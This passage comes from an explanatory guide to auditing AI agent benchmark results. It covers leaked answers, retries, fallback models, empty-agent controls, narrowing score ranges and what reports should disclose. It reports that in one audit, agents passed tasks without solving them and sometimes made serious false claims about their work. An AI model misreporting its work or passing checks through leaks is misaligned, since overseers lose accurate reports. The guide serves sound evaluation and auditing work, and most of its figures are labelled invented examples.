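The "leaks first" column reverses the original order. Leaks account for 13 removals when they come first and nine when they come last, but the total stays at 43 because the auditor removes each pass only once. A developer who wants to play down leaks could therefore put them last. Li and colleagues state in *KernelAudit* that their order is only a reporting convention. A report can avoid the problem by giving the number of passes each fault affects and how many of those no other fault affects.

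As the 52 in the bottom row shows, the auditor can't just add up the fault counts and subtract the total, because that would count nine passes twice and leave 66 instead of 75.

The overlap was even larger in a real audit by Sediqin and colleagues, who examined 84 recorded passes by five agents on Agents' Last Exam. Regrading did not confirm 34 of the passes. In 31, the agent had not worked out the answer, and in 7 it had made a serious false claim about its work. For 20, five further runs gave inconsistent results. These failures add up to 92, more than the number of passes, yet 19 passes cleared all four checks, so some passes failed more than one.

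Those 19 are 22.6% of the 84, but the other 77.4% were not necessarily false, because a pass counted as failing if nobody could rerun its grader or if the agent solved the task once and failed it later. The stability check was noisy. In one set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent results on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another set with the same settings, it did so on 46.0% of 50 tasks chosen at random from those 87.

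Subtracting a control's score from the system's score also causes an error, because the two may have passed different tasks. Suppose the empty agent passes 16 of the 200 invented tasks, or 8%. The developer's agent passed only ten of those 16, so subtracting 8 points would also deduct the six it failed. On tau-bench's airline tasks, subtraction would give a negative score, because the do-nothing agent beat the GPT-4o agent.

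### Narrowing the range

The 43 removed passes and ten dropped tasks leave the auditor with 53 open cases, not all of which need a new run. The table continues the invented example, using the order that puts retries first.

| Open cases | How to settle them | Invented finding | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 retries and 12 fallback passes | Read the logs | Two retries followed an outage; the agent had failed the other 24 tasks by itself | 38.5% to 52.0% |
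| 8 passes that an empty agent also gets | Regrade the saved work with a stricter grader | 5 pass | 41.0% to 50.5% |
| 9 passes with leaked answers | Do one sealed attempt at each | 5 pass | 43.5% to 48.5% |
| 10 dropped tasks | Do one sealed attempt at each | 3 pass | 45.0% |

Reading the logs narrows the range the most and takes the least effort. If the logs didn't record why each retry happened or whether the main system had tried a task before the fallback did, those 26 cases would remain unresolved. The auditor also needs to check the logs themselves, for example with tests like those *CascadeLedger* applies to switches between models.

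The auditor shouldn't rerun only the 24 tasks that the agent itself failed. That would give the agent a second attempt at tasks it may have failed through bad luck, while keeping any passes it got through good luck, and so bring back the retries that the audit had just removed. If the records are too poor to distinguish the agent's own failures from outages, it is better to rerun all 200 tasks with one attempt each, the fallback off and the routes to the answers closed.

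As an estimate for similar tasks, the final 45.0% still has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even if the 200 tasks are independent. It also depends on single attempts at 19 tasks and on the audit having missed no faults in the 75 passes it never reopened.

### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to repeat the invented audit. The table gives a minimum, with invented entries where a number helps.

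| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and every task started | The agent alone, one attempt per task; 200 tasks started and 10 dropped, with a reason for each |
| Passes by route | 92 by the agent on the first attempt, 2 by the agent after an outage, 24 by retries or the fallback |
| Each control's null expectation, threshold and result | The empty agent should pass 0 tasks and passed 16 |
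| Each detector's performance on planted faults and clean runs | The leak detector caught 18 of 20 planted leaks and flagged 1 of 20 clean runs |
| Passes affected by each fault, in total and alone | Leaks affected 13 passes, 9 of which had no other fault |
| The range before reruns and the estimate after them | 37.5% to 64.0%, then 45.0% |
| Other runs, metrics and model versions tried | Every run started, including unpublished ones |
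| The conditions of the run | Versions of the model, harness and tasks; internet rules; date |
| The evidence | The agent's actions, the tools' replies and the changes they made |

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that the internet rules need particular care because a total ban makes no sense for tasks that require looking something up. For those tasks, the paper recommends recording the date of the task and every source the agent retrieved, and for closed tasks, a list of permitted sites. It also recommends that developers disclose the hardware and prices so that readers can work out how long a run took and what it cost.

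The report should include the audit's own history as well. For every bug, Li and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audit*, ask for eight things:

- an identifier and the type of failure
- when and how the team found it
- which results it affected
- how it appeared in the published numbers
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- the fix, with a test that fails on the old code
- each affected result before and after the fix
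- whether the bug is fixed, still open or outside the audit's scope

They consider an entry impossible to audit if it leaves out how the bug appeared in the numbers or how much the fix changed them.
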